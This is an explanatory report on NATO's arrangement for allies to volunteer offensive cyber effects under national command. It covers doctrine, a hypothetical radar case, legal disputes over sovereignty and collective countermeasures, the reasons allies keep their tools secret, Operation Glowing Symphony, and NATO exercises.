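
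The ally then conducts its own review of the target. NATO expects this national process to run in parallel with its own, and the two may reach different conclusions. In a reservation to NATO's joint targeting doctrine, for example, the United States says it defines a "target" less broadly than the alliance does and may follow American doctrine instead. An ally's lawyers could therefore reject a control centre that NATO's lawyers had approved. Somebody with national authority must also approve the operation, and in Denmark that approval involves parliament. The order of these national steps probably varies between allies.

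Most of the technical work happens before the two hours begin. The Royal Danish Defence College divides an offensive operation into four phases: preparation, access, presence and effect. For the radar network, operators would first study the system and, if possible, rehearse on a copy of it. They would then find a way in, perhaps through a maintenance contractor's laptop, and stay hidden until it was time to cut off the data. An ally that already had access from earlier intelligence work might be able to accept a request at short notice, but one starting from nothing might need far longer than the commander could wait.

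The plan may also have to change during this time, for example if a software update at the control centre cuts off the ally's access. NATO therefore wants its cyber staff to stay in constant contact with the relevant command about volunteered effects.

The ally must decide how much to tell the others. Danish doctrine warns that one unit might switch off a server while another is still copying data from it. To avoid this, it says allies can share details of both the technology and the planned effect, share only the effect with its place and time, or share neither and try to keep their operations apart. In the radar case, the ally would have to share at least the effect and its timing, because NATO's pilots need to know when the network will stop detecting aircraft.

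### Two hours under national command

At 02:00 one of the ally's own officers gives the order. The NATO commander coordinates with the cyber unit through the plan but cannot give it orders. The two sides would presumably agree beforehand on a final confirmation and a way to call the operation off. The Royal Danish Defence College recommends including controls that let operators adjust or end an operation. NATO has published no rule on how much warning an ally must give before it withdraws. If the ally stopped at 01:50, the commander would have to learn of it in time to turn the aircraft back.

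It may be hard to tell from outside whether the effect has worked, because the radars might keep transmitting while the batteries receive nothing. Danish doctrine warns commanders that when one of their own radar monitors shows an empty airspace, either the sky is empty or the system is not working properly. The enemy crew would face the same doubt, which helps the aircraft, but NATO's sensors might not show whether the crew was unable to see the aircraft or was waiting.

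If its operators still had access to the network, the ally could check from inside. It might not want to share what they saw, and NATO acknowledges that the complexity and classification of cyber operations can make them harder to assess. The commander may have to accept a short report that the effect is in place, without seeing the evidence.

### Where NATO and the ally can refuse

NATO and the offering ally each have several chances to stop the radar operation, although NATO has not published the rules for all of them.

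| Stage | How NATO can refuse | How the ally can refuse | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council approval | Any member can block the operation or its rules of engagement | The ally can do the same as a Council member | Published |
| Planning | The commander can choose jamming or bombing instead | No request has reached the ally yet | Published |
| Targeting | A board can leave the control centre off the target list | The ally can reject the target in its own review | Published, except for how the two reviews fit together |
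| Offer | The commander can turn down an offer, for example because its conditions are too strict | The ally can decline, or offer a smaller effect | The voluntary principle is public; the exchange of offers is inferred |
| National authorisation | NATO has no say | Ministers, or parliament where the law requires it, can withhold consent | National control is public; the procedure varies |
| Execution | The commander can withdraw the request or keep the aircraft on the ground | The ally can stop at any moment | National command is public; the cancellation procedure is inferred |

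If the ally refuses, the operation cannot go ahead unless another ally can take its place. A NATO refusal has less effect because members can also conduct offensive operations on their own authority. If a NATO board left the control centre off the list, the ally could still attack it in its own name.

### Command without control

In a May 2026 paper subtitled *Command Without Control in SCEPVA*, C2COE argues that this division of authority adapts to states' sovereign control over their cyber capabilities. C2COE therefore does not consider it a flaw in doctrine or design that a commander depends on a unit without being able to direct it.

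The argument is persuasive as an explanation, because NATO would probably have received very few of its members' hackers if it had insisted on commanding them. But a deliberate arrangement can still have drawbacks. NATO states that integrating forces is generally the most effective way to conduct an operation, but concedes that this may not be feasible for volunteered cyber effects. In the radar case, the drawback is that the ally might withdraw late and the commander could not overrule it.

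"Command" also overstates the commander's role, because the commander directs the aircraft and decides whether they should rely on the ally's effect, but does not direct the cyber unit. C2COE calls SCEPVA NATO's "current" framework, which leaves room for a different arrangement later.

### Defensive actions that need an ally

During the relief operation, malware that attackers control from a rented server abroad begins to spread through NATO's mission network. NATO's defenders can isolate the infected computers, remove the malware and block traffic from the server. They have no authorised access to the server itself, so shutting it down falls under SCEPVA, according to paragraph 2.18 of AJP-3.20.

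NATO does not explain the rule, but there are practical reasons for it. Shutting down the server means interfering with a computer on another state's territory, possibly one that belongs to an innocent company, and some government has to authorise that and answer for it. A rule based on motive would also be easy to stretch, since a government can describe almost any attack on an enemy network as defensive. The Royal Danish Defence College similarly classes an operation that changes an adversary's systems as offensive, even when its purpose is defensive.

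Paragraph 3.8 adds a political condition by limiting offensive operations to those the Council has approved. An approved operation already has agreed objectives, rules of engagement and a legal basis. If the malware appeared in peacetime, it might fall outside any such operation, and calling in an ally's hackers would need the Council's express approval. Without that check, a commander could risk drawing allies into a conflict over something they had never discussed, the same danger Arts saw in unilateral American operations.

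NATO's doctrine likewise leaves the Council to consider the legitimacy and authority of effects used below the threshold of armed conflict. NATO does not define "express approval" there, so it is unclear whether the silence procedure would be enough.

### Each ally's own reading of the law

NATO requires allies conducting cyber operations on its behalf to follow international law and their own laws. In the radar case, the law of armed conflict limits them to military objectives and forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. An air-defence control centre is a straightforward target unless civilian airports also depend on it. Lawyers would then have to treat it as a "dual-use" object, decide whether it was still a military objective, and consider whether two hours without radar could cause a collision. Malware that nobody could aim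 or contain would be unlawful even if the radar network was a lawful target.

The allies avoided some difficult questions in AJP-3.20. Michael Schmitt, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020), considers this wise, because those questions might have prevented agreement on the text. One is whether a cyber operation that causes no damage or injury is an "attack", and so subject to the rules on attacks. An operation that disables a radar for two hours could raise this question. Kasper and Veersalu found that by 2026 the allies that had published positions agreed that an operation is an attack if it can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death, damage or destruction. Several allies still considered it an open question whether data can be an object of attack.

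The ally's operators might reach the radar network through a server in a neutral country. Under AJP-3.20, each state interprets the law of neutrality for itself when it provides a volunteered effect, so one ally might use the server and another might look for a different route.

The British reservation on sovereignty also affects what counts as a wrong against an ally. If sovereignty is not a separate rule, a hostile cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on intervention. That ban covers only coercion in matters that international law leaves to each state, such as its elections. The Lieber Institute article calls the British position operationally problematic because under it many hostile operations against allies would not be unlawful.

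France takes almost the opposite view and considers any state cyberattack on French systems, or any effect that a state produces by digital means on French territory, a breach of sovereignty. Kasper and Veersalu found that Britain still held its position in 2026, with some American support. ComplexDiscovery also reports areas of practical agreement. Most allies would probably consider an operation a breach if it caused substantial harm on another state's territory, but not if its effects were negligible. On that approach, passing unnoticed through a neutral server would probably be lawful, although a government that shared the French view might disagree.

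### Acting for a victim below the threshold of armed attack

The radar case is legally simple in one respect, because other states may help defend the victim of an armed attack. Most hostile cyber operations fall short of an armed attack. If such an operation is unlawful, the victim may take a countermeasure, a proportionate act that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the responsible state stop or repair the harm. The victim could, for example, break into the attacker's server. States disagree about whether an ally may take countermeasures on the victim's behalf, and NATO calls the matter unsettled in a footnote to AJP-3.20.

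In the CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, ransomware delays hospital operations and trains and disrupts the courts' filing systems in a country with limited cyber defences. The country traces the ransomware to another state's armed forces and asks its allies to name the attacker publicly, impose sanctions and destroy the attacker's offensive cyber capabilities. The CCDCOE concludes that the ransomware breached the country's sovereignty, but that it was probably not a use of force, because its effects were not severe enough, and was not coercive enough to be a prohibited intervention. The allies may name the attacker and impose sanctions. Their counter-attack would need a right to take countermeasures on the victim's behalf, which the CCDCOE treats as a proposal for developing the law.

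The outcome would be harsher for the victim on the British view that sovereignty is not a rule. The attacker would then have broken none of the three rules the CCDCOE considers, and even the victim would have no ground for a countermeasure. A British lawyer could avoid this result by taking a wider view of coercion or by finding another rule that the attacker had broken.

Estonia opened the public debate in May 2019, when President Kersti Kaljulaid said that states which were not directly injured could take countermeasures to support the victim. France rejected the idea in September 2019. Delerue, in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025), found that eleven states had taken positions by February 2025. Six clearly supported some form of countermeasure by uninjured states: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. Of these six,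 only Estonia and Poland are in NATO. Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough state practice, or enough acceptance by states that the practice was lawful, to conclude that international law allowed such countermeasures.

Delerue also finds that states often confuse two reasons for responding to an attack on another state: the attacker has breached an obligation owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression, or the victim has asked for help. When a NATO member requests a volunteered effect, the second reason would usually apply.

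Supporters appeal to fairness, since a country with few cyber experts may be unable to respond on its own even though its allies could. They also argue that if allies may help a victim fight off an armed attack, it seems odd to forbid them a milder response to a lesser wrong. However, the UN Charter expressly recognises collective self-defence and contains no such provision for countermeasures. There is also a risk of blaming the wrong state, because attackers often hide behind other people's computers. If the victim made that mistake, several countries could end up breaking the law against an innocent one.

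Public practice offers little guidance. Jackson and Paddeu (2024), in *Countermeasures of others*, suggest that victims may have secretly sought or received such help, and that states may impose measures without recognising that they breach the target's rights. The lack of known examples is therefore weak evidence that states never do this. But other governments cannot accept or reject a practice they do not know about, so secret cooperation does little to establish a legal rule.

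Legal scholars disagree about whether a state may lawfully take cyber countermeasures on a victim's behalf. Schmitt and Watts (2021), in *Collective Cyber Countermeasures*, conclude that it may, though they accept that the law is unsettled. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, concludes that a state with no injury of its own may not, although it may help the victim take its own countermeasures if the help breaks no other rule. For example, an ally could supply intelligence about the attacker's server while the victim's operators shut it down. A victim without a capable cyber unit would need the ally to carry out the operation. If the ally handed over its tools instead, it would give up the secrecy that SCEPVA allows it to keep.

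The outcome of this dispute matters less to the United States, which treats any use of force as an armed attack. Most allies reserve that term for graver uses of force. The United States can therefore claim a right of self-defence, alone or with others, against some operations that its allies would consider too minor to trigger that right. It would still need another justification for striking back against ransomware that did not amount to a use of force.

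Kasper and Veersalu's 2026 paper narrows the disagreement among allies but does not resolve it for countermeasures by states other than the victim. They found that allies agree that the victim's own countermeasures must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it, and need not be cyber operations. The points of agreement that ComplexDiscovery reports do not include countermeasures by other states, and Kasper and Veersalu warn that a government's silence on an issue does not signal agreement. They want the revised AJP-3.20 to build on the views that allies share, and suggest that these could become a formal NATO position.

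The Belfer Center's *Securing Tomorrow* (2026) still lists the law on allies acting together in cyberspace among the field's less settled questions. If the victim in the CCDCOE's scenario were a NATO member and requested a counter-attack, Estonia could accept the request as lawful, but France would have to refuse under its 2019 position.

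## Why allies offer effects and keep the tools secret

NATO's members plan much of their defence by telling one another what forces they have, yet they volunteer cyber effects without revealing how they produce them. In *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations*, the Danish army major Mikkel Storm Jensen argues that five characteristics of offensive cyber capabilities give their owners good reason to hide them, even from allies. By his count, at least 16 of the 30 members NATO had in 2022 possessed such capabilities or wanted them.

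Jensen used public sources and discussed his findings with people experienced in such operations, including General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. He acknowledges taking each characteristic to its theoretical extreme to make the argument clear. The article is therefore better evidence of why an ally would want to keep a tool secret than of how much allies tell each other in practice.

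### What NATO knows about its members' forces

Members expect to hear in advance about major changes to one another's conventional forces. Türkiye bought a Russian air-defence system in 2019, and in June 2020 the United States suddenly announced it would withdraw 9,500 troops from Germany. Jensen takes other allies' strong reactions to both decisions as a sign of how used they are to coordinating.

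Defensive cyber work has followed the same pattern. NATO began to consider coordinating it in 2002 and began doing so in practice when attackers struck Estonia in 2007. Members now routinely share information about threats, and some also have bilateral agreements. In May 2008, for example, the US and German defence ministries signed a memorandum on defending computer networks, according to *NATO Allies Need to Come to Terms With Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2019).

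NATO also depends on members' satellites for services such as communications. The owners keep control of the satellites, much as an ally that offers cyber effects keeps control of its cyber unit. But NATO's staff can test a satellite link before an operation, and using the link does not stop it from working again.

| Military means | What NATO knows in advance | Who controls their use |
|---|---|---|
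| Conventional forces | The size, equipment and readiness of declared units | Governments decide whether to lend them; NATO commanders then direct them, within national caveats |
| Defensive cyber | Threat information and members' response teams | NATO on its own networks, members on theirs |
| Satellite services | The service it will receive | The satellite's owner |
| Nuclear weapons | Their general characteristics and means of delivery | The United States, the United Kingdom and France, each for its own weapons |
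| Offensive cyber | In principle nothing, until an ally makes an offer | The offering ally, if NATO accepts the offer |

Jensen's claim that NATO coordinates offensive cyber less than nuclear weapons is convincing when it comes to what allies know about each other's capabilities. When he wrote, for instance, planners knew that German Tornado bombers could deliver a nuclear weapon. Unlike an advanced cyber tool, a warhead works just as well after an enemy learns about it, and a government that wants to deter an attack has reason to reveal that it has one.

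The claim is weaker on control. Allies decide whether to use their own nuclear weapons, as they do with cyber weapons, and SCEPVA at least gives commanders a regular procedure for requesting a cyber effect and fitting it into a plan. France does not take part in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, so the nuclear comparison rests mainly on American and British weapons. Jensen also had to infer from public doctrine that NATO knows little about members' cyber tools, which he calls only "likely", and classified planning may be closer than he could see.

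### Secrecy and uncertain effects

The first characteristic is that advanced tools depend on secrecy, and each ally that learns of the flaw a tool exploits could leak it. Allies share other secrets, but Jensen argues that cyber tools are harder to share than intelligence. A government can tell an ally that an enemy ship will sail at midnight without saying how it found out. During the Second World War, Britain passed on intelligence from broken German codes and let its allies believe that spies had supplied it.

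The same approach does not work well for a cyber operation. Allies need to know something about the method to judge whether the operation will succeed, whether it is lawful and whether it will interfere with their own operations. NATO has found even ordinary intelligence hard to share. It had no centre for combining members' intelligence until 2006, and still depends largely on what they volunteer. American officials have warned that allies with Chinese equipment in their phone networks might receive less intelligence.

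Habit may add to the secrecy. Jensen suspects that intelligence services classify common tools as strictly as rare ones because they have always worked that way. Offensive cyber units often grew out of these services, and when Jensen wrote, one officer commanded both US Cyber Command, which carries out the US military's cyber operations, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

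The second characteristic is uncertainty about effects. Engineers can test a bomb against a model of its target, but a network may no longer match the model by the time of the operation. Jacobsen (2019), in *NATOs offensive cyberspaceoperationer*, adds that a tool needs constant maintenance as its target changes, so a state with more tools needs more technicians. A skilled defender may also notice intruders but leave them alone and feed them false information, so that the intruders wrongly believe they can shut the system down.

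If an ally promised to disable a radar network, the pilots flying past it could not check any of this themselves. Their commander could demand details the ally did not want to give, take the ally's word, or bomb the radar. Jensen expects commanders to prefer a conventional attack when people would die if a cyber effect failed. Jacobsen likewise expects NATO to use cyber effects mostly against targets that will not decide an operation's outcome, where repeated server failures and garbled messages can still wear an enemy down.

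An operation can also do more than anyone intended. In 2017 Russia tried to disrupt Ukrainian infrastructure by encrypting computers, and the malware, NotPetya, spread to companies around the world, including Maersk and FedEx. Allies that knew only the intended effect of an operation would have little warning of such a spread. Escalation is also hard to predict, because the victim may not know who attacked or whether it has found all the damage. It might then overestimate the threat and retaliate too strongly, or retaliate against the wrong country.

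### Espionage, single use and reuse

The third characteristic is that attacks compete with espionage. The flaw that lets an operator shut down a server may also let a spy read its data for years, and an attack tends to expose the flaw. Jacobsen gives the example of a Danish effect that leads a software maker to fix a flaw that British or American spies were relying on. The United States has an internal procedure for deciding whether to keep such flaws secret or report them so companies can fix them. NATO has no equivalent, probably because its members disagree about how to balance spying, defence and attack.

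To avoid such a collision, Denmark would have to reveal its method or the other allies would have to reveal theirs. Jensen thinks allies are more likely to keep their methods secret and accept that a volunteered effect may occasionally close one of their own sources.

The fourth characteristic is that a flaw may be usable only once, and allies may want to use it for different purposes. If two allies have independently found the same flaw, one might use it to disrupt a minor supply office while the other is saving it for an air-defence network. Jensen gives no example of this happening between allies, and secrecy would probably hide one.

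There is better evidence that a tool can lose its value once it is discovered. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, took years to develop and test before it sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Jacobsen notes that Stuxnet could no longer destroy centrifuges once the Iranians had found it. The loss would matter less to a state that could find new software flaws quickly, for instance with AI.

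The fifth characteristic is that adversaries can reuse a tool. A bomb destroys itself when it explodes, but a victim may be able to recover malware, alter it and use it against the attacker's allies. Criminals had adapted parts of Stuxnet by September 2010. Jensen also cites hacking tools that the NSA lost in or before 2013. North Korea used them in WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware that disrupted British hospitals, and Russia exploited the same flaws in NotPetya.

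The NSA case supports his point less than the Stuxnet case does, because the tools became public through a theft or a leak, not through a victim recovering them after an attack. It does show a danger in sharing tools with allies, since each new holder is another place they could be stolen from. An ally that has used a tool could reduce the danger by warning others to repair the flaw it exploits, but the warning would also make the tool useless. According to Jensen, American authorities did not warn organisations in the United States about some flaws until 2019, three years after the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lost the tools that exploited them.

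### Operation Glowing Symphony

In November 2016, a year before NATO approved its principles for volunteered effects, US Cyber Command began Operation Glowing Symphony, an American operation against the Islamic State group's online propaganda. The United States has declassified parts of the record, which provide a rare account of how a cyber operation can divide a government and affect its allies.

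The task force, Ares, sent phishing emails to get into the group's networks and took over administrators' accounts, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*. It focused on ten core accounts and servers that the group used to distribute its material. After mapping the network, the operators deleted content and locked out the group's media staff. They then caused faults that looked like ordinary computer problems, which frustrated the staff and pushed some of them towards less secure tools that could reveal their locations.

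Much of the material was on commercial servers outside Iraq and Syria. Nakashima (2017) reported in the Washington Post article *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate* that the Pentagon had listed about 35 countries that might be hosting it, some of them American allies in Europe. Officials spent weeks arguing about whether to tell them.

The heads of the CIA, the State Department, the FBI and the wider intelligence community wanted to notify the host countries, especially allies, to protect cooperation with them. The defence secretary, Ash Carter, and his senior commanders replied that the military already had the authority it needed. They also feared that news of the operation would leak, warn the Islamic State and expose American methods. Germany was a particular concern because relations had suffered when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor,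 revealed that the agency had intercepted Chancellor Angela Merkel's calls. The United States eventually notified 15 countries and acted in about a third of them, according to The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies*.

The memorandum that Washington and Berlin had signed in 2008 covered network defence, but it evidently did not settle what either government should do before attacking a third party's files on a server in the other's country. The Americans debated whether they needed to give notice, not whether to ask permission.

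Espionage caused a second dispute. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, reported from the declassified files that at least one agency formally objected to the plan. A former official described part of the argument as a classic debate of "collect vs destroy". Removing the group's propaganda could close accounts from which the United States or its allies were quietly learning about its plans. Carter later complained, in a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, that intelligence agencies "tended to delay or try to prevent" the use of Cyber Command's tools.

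The objections went to the defence secretary and then to senior officials meeting at the White House, who changed the plan. U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* records that the delay prevented the command from carrying out part of the operation as first designed. The assessment also lists the paperwork each mission required, including a legal review, a political assessment and an estimate of what intelligence the United States might gain or lose.

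These conflicts arose within one government, even though the NSA and Cyber Command had the same commander. Jensen concludes that allies would find such conflicts still harder to settle, since they would have to reveal their sources to a foreign service. That seems right for NATO as a whole, but a few close allies did work together. Cox reported for Motherboard that Cyber Command asked GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, for assistance. Cyber Command's diagram of the operation included action by partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Martelle (2018), in *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY*, found Dutch and Israeli contacts listed on a heavily redacted notification plan, though their role is unknown.

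Cyber Command even proposed giving allies specific targets to attack. In its after-action notes, U.S. Cyber Command (2016) asked whether the allies' own checks would be enough to prevent collisions with American operations, and recommended a written agreement on this. Handing over a target could make sense because a partner might have better access or fewer legal restrictions at home, according to Defense News' *What new documents say about US partner cyber operations* (2020). These exchanges suggest that the obstacles Jensen describes are easier to overcome in a small group with a common enemy.

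American officials also disagreed about what the operation had achieved. Cyber Command judged that it had made the Islamic State lose time and resources. About a month into the campaign, intelligence officers concluded that the effect was short-lived at best, because the group restored its content or moved it to new servers. A former defence official told Nakashima that the military counted temporary disruption as success, while intelligence analysts wanted proof of lasting disruption.

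Outside evidence does not settle whether the operation worked. Martelle points to a study that found English-language extremist activity on Twitter fell markedly around November 2016 and did not recover. But the Islamic State was also losing camera operators and editors on the battlefield, so its output would probably have fallen anyway. If American agencies with access to the same intelligence could not agree whether an operation had worked, a NATO commander would struggle to judge one from an ally's brief report.

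In 2018 the United States loosened its approval rules, which reduced delays in Washington but did not reassure the countries hosting the servers. An article in Lawfare pointed out that Cyber Command's new strategy of operating close to adversaries could mean acting on servers in a country such as Denmark. *NATO's needed offensive cyber capabilities* (Iftimie, 2020), a brief for the NATO Defense College, warned that uncoordinated operations could cause friction between allies and even "cyber fratricide", in which one ally mistakes another's online identities for hostile ones.

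### Sharing details, offering an effect or acting alone

Jensen argues that an ally with a useful tool has three options, which distribute the risks differently.

An ally offering a cyber effect can explain its methods to the other allies, or at least to the most influential ones. The offering ally then bears most of the risk. A leak could ruin the operation and expose the intelligence behind it, and NATO might still decline the offer. In return, the other allies can judge for themselves whether the operation is lawful and likely to work.

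An ally can offer the effect without revealing the tool, as SCEPVA allows. This protects the tool and moves most of the risk to the other allies. Their forces may rely on an operation that fails. These allies may also lose an intelligence source or a tool of their own, face criticism for an operation they would have considered unlawful, or later suffer an attack with a modified version of the same malware. They also share the consequences if the enemy escalates. They can refuse the offer, but they have to decide without the information they need to judge how large these risks are.

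The ally can also keep its secret by acting without telling anyone, or by going ahead after NATO has refused. The other members then face the same dangers without a chance to object, and the operation could draw them into a conflict. The acting ally may lose their trust.

How much an ally has to reveal depends partly on its size. Denmark usually fights only in coalitions, and it may care more about earning goodwill in Washington, which it counts on for protection, than about the direct damage to an enemy. If American officials asked how a Danish operation worked, Denmark would find it hard to refuse. Jensen expects Denmark would try to tell only the United States. The United States can more easily decline to explain its own operations, and might expect forgiveness if it acted without asking.

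Allies, whether small or large, do not always give in to the United States. Jensen notes that Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom were all slow to exclude the Chinese company Huawei from their phone networks despite American pressure. But his argument suggests that SCEPVA protects a small state's secrets less well than its rules imply. The state may keep its methods from most of the alliance and still have to reveal them to the United States, the member whose opinion matters most. *Småstater og cybervåben*, an earlier article by Jensen in Danish, concluded that cyber weapons shift the balance somewhat in favour of small states, but that a country as closely tied to NATO as Denmark has less freedom to use them.

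### Objections about command and time

David Bailey, a senior legal adviser at US Army Cyber Command, told a conference in November 2019 that he liked the idea of volunteered effects, but thought national command would make it difficult "to achieve that level of coordination that we're used to in military operations", according to C4ISRNET. At the same event, Massimiliano Signoretti, a legal adviser at the CCDCOE, doubted that commanders would feel confident approving capabilities they did not possess. He also expected trouble keeping the contributing nation's identity confidential.

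Jensen accepts most of this, but argues that SCEPVA lets NATO train, write doctrine and sometimes use cyber effects despite a conflict over secrecy that it cannot remove. C2COE defends the arrangement on similar grounds. Neither defence answers Signoretti's point, because knowing why an ally will not explain its tool gives a commander no more reason to trust the tool.

The five characteristics may not be the whole explanation either. Christian-Marc Lifländer, a NATO official, recalled "quite huge differences of opinion" among allies about offensive cyber capabilities before they agreed on SCEPVA, according to The Record. Jensen also notes that Denmark openly offered "cyber weapons" in 2018 while NATO avoided the term. The characteristics explain why a state with good tools would hide them, but not why members with no tools to protect disliked the subject. For those members, an arrangement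 that kept offensive operations under national control was also a political compromise.

In a 2022 essay published by the Joint Air Power Competence Centre, Jan Kallberg, Todd Arnold and Stephen Hamilton of the US Army Cyber Institute object mainly that SCEPVA would be too slow. They expect future wars to develop as quickly as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in February 2022, while an ally might need days or even weeks to consider a request and release a capability. They also think voluntary contributions conflict with collective defence, which they say assumes an obligation to help. They add that national cyber forces still operate largely on their own and have little ability to work together.

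Their worry about time has some support. General Stephen Townsend has described how the coalition interfered with communications at an Islamic State headquarters in Iraq, forcing its leaders to reveal their backup command posts by moving to them, before the coalition struck. Defense News reports that planning and coordination took weeks in what appears to be the same case. The American approval process caused at least part of that delay, so a request that also had to pass between NATO and an ally could take longer.

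Kallberg, Arnold and Hamilton propose that pairs of allies agree before a war on what they will share. They would grade each tool from 1 to 7 for both its expected effect and how easily it could spread out of control, and specify a class of target, such as air defences. A publicly known tool gets the lowest grade for effect, and a highly specialised tool based on a secret flaw gets the highest. JAPCC gives the example of a state X that agrees to supply state Y with tools against air defences up to grade 5 for effect and grade 3 for spread. Y offers X only grade 3 for effect but accepts grade 5 for spread. When war comes, Y asks for the strongest tool the agreement allows, and X delivers one immediately.

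The scheme has an advantage over a general promise because each state knows beforehand what kind of help it may receive. Neither has to reveal a particular tool until the other asks for it. The main drawback is that X eventually hands over the tool itself, whereas under SCEPVA X would keep the tool and deliver only the effect. Y might then leak the tool, use it carelessly or keep a copy. Jensen's characteristics of secrecy and reuse describe these dangers.

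The agreement would also remove only one source of delay. Jacobsen argues that a state has to get into an enemy's networks in peacetime if it wants a sophisticated tool ready for the start of a war. The state would still have to do that work after signing the agreement, and the tool might no longer work on the day Y requests it.

### Sharing ordinary tools

Jensen more modestly proposes that allies classify ordinary tools less strictly than advanced ones, so that they can share the ordinary tools and coordinate their use. He also suggests that, as the field matures, governments might move this work from the intelligence services to the regular armed forces, where secrecy is less of a habit.

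The war in Ukraine lends the idea some support. An article in Lawfare concludes from more than three years of fighting that offensive cyber operations work best as part of a steady campaign, and that quantity matters more than quality in the long run. If so, allies could gain more from sharing many simple tools than from guarding a few excellent ones. Sharing would also let their operators train together, which would partly address the complaint about interoperability.

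Glowing Symphony suggests that less secrecy would solve only part of the problem. A former defence official told Nakashima that the operation "didn't require exquisite tools", since it consisted largely of logging in with stolen passwords and deleting files. It still caused weeks of argument in Washington. Jensen sees the difficulty of coordinating such simple operations as a sign that governments classify too much. But two of the main disputes were about where the servers were and what intelligence would be lost, and both would have arisen even if every ally had known how the operators got in. Allies that shared ordinary tools would still need to agree on when one of them may act on another's territory, and on who gives way when an attack would cut off an intelligence source.

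Ordinary tools are also less useful against a strong opponent. Jacobsen expects capable states to find and fix their own weaknesses better than the Islamic State did, so a NATO commander facing a modern air-defence network would probably need an advanced tool. Jensen thinks a serious crisis would make allies more willing to share information about such tools, and that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine may already have done so. He still expects advanced capabilities to remain largely outside NATO's coordination, and some members to act alone or consult only the United States.

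## 2022 to 2026: evidence of use and calls for a firmer commitment

NATO has never publicly confirmed that an ally provided a cyber effect to one of its operations, and no ally is known to have said that it provided one. Most public evidence of how SCEPVA works in practice comes from exercises. Russian cyber attacks and sabotage in Europe have led officials and analysts to ask for a firmer commitment than voluntary offers. In July 2026 the North Atlantic Council announced that it had strengthened the arrangement but did not explain how.

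### No confirmed use

Well-informed sources still describe SCEPVA in terms of what allies might do. In May 2026 C2COE summarised what an ally may provide and on what terms, but gave no example of an ally doing so. Crowther (2026), a former special assistant to SACEUR, wrote in *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges* that NATO would request help from national cyber units "if necessary", and also gave no example.

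National commanders are just as careful. At a conference in Warsaw in May 2026, someone asked General Karol Molenda, head of Poland's Cyber Command, whether Poland conducts offensive operations. According to Defence24's *NATO allies rethink cyber posture amid growing attacks*, he did not answer directly because such work is classified, but he acknowledged that Poland has teams ready to carry out an attack if politicians decide to.

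NATO may simply have had little need for volunteered effects. An effect would normally have to support a NATO operation, and since 2018 those operations have been mainly training, peacekeeping and patrols. A peacekeeping force in Kosovo, for example, seldom needs to disable an air-defence network. If so, the lack of known cases is weak evidence of how allies would respond to a request in a major war.

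Outsiders also cannot conclude that allies have never provided a cyber effect. The target may have mistaken a failed server for an ordinary fault, and the offering ally may have asked NATO to keep its identity confidential. Journalists and researchers learned much of what is known about Operation Glowing Symphony, the American campaign against Islamic State propaganda, by using American freedom-of-information law, but NATO is not subject to any such law.

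Refusals are even harder to find out about. A successful operation may leave traces on the target's network, but if an ally turned down a request, only a few officials in Mons and the ally's capital would know. To judge how dependable voluntary help is, a state would need to know how many requests allies received, how many they accepted and how long they took to answer. NATO has published none of these figures.

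### What exercises have tested

In late 2018, a few months after leaders approved SCEPVA, NATO tried it out in its annual Cyber Coalition exercise. About 700 cyber experts in different countries took part, according to Shephard Media's *NATO exercises cyber defences as threat grows* (2018). In the scenario, NATO was supporting a fictional east African country during an election when a hostile state attacked. Malware contaminated the drinking water, and hackers diverted trains carrying troops meant to guard polling stations.

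The exercise was mainly defensive, but it also tested how NATO might use cyber weapons that members had made available. The commanders discussed using them but decided not to. US Colonel Don Lewis, deputy director of the new Cyberspace Operations Centre, said that they had to consider the risk of collateral damage, as with other weapons. That outcome is realistic, but it shows little about how NATO and an ally would carry out an offensive cyber operation together.

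The CCDCOE in Tallinn runs a more offensive exercise, Crossed Swords. The Spanish Defence Staff's *The Joint Cyberspace Command has participated in the cyber defence exercise* (2023) describes it as an annual test of how multinational teams carry out offensive cyber operations. The 2025 edition brought together about 240 people from some 40 countries. Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) quotes the centre's director, Tõnis Saar, as saying at the opening that cyberspace required "a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities".

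Crossed Swords trains people in skills they would need for SCEPVA, but it is not necessarily a rehearsal for it. NATO has 32 members, so at least eight of the 40 countries could not have offered effects as allies. Dall and Hladky (2025), in *Exercise Crossed Swords*, list offensive units "under command" and "volunteers" among the participants. "Volunteers" sounds like contributing allies, but it may refer to civilian hackers like those of Ukraine's "IT Army", because the organisers were also testing how to work with such hackers.

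The 2025 organisers also had staff plan operations first without AI and then with it. They ran openly available language models on a small server and gave them the scenario and NATO documents, including the AJP-3.20 doctrine. Dall and Hladky report that the models took seconds to produce results that staff would have needed several hours to compile, though an expert still had to check them for errors and gaps. This could shorten the paperwork on NATO's side of a request, but not a parliamentary debate in the offering country.

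Exercises can also leave out preparation, the slowest part of an operation. The cyber headquarters at Crossed Swords 2021 joined the scenario in its second phase, just before the planned attack. Its commander, Uko Valtenberg, told Arik and colleagues that nobody played some of the necessary roles, such as cyber intelligence. The published accounts do not make clear whether any government has used an exercise to practise its own approval process.

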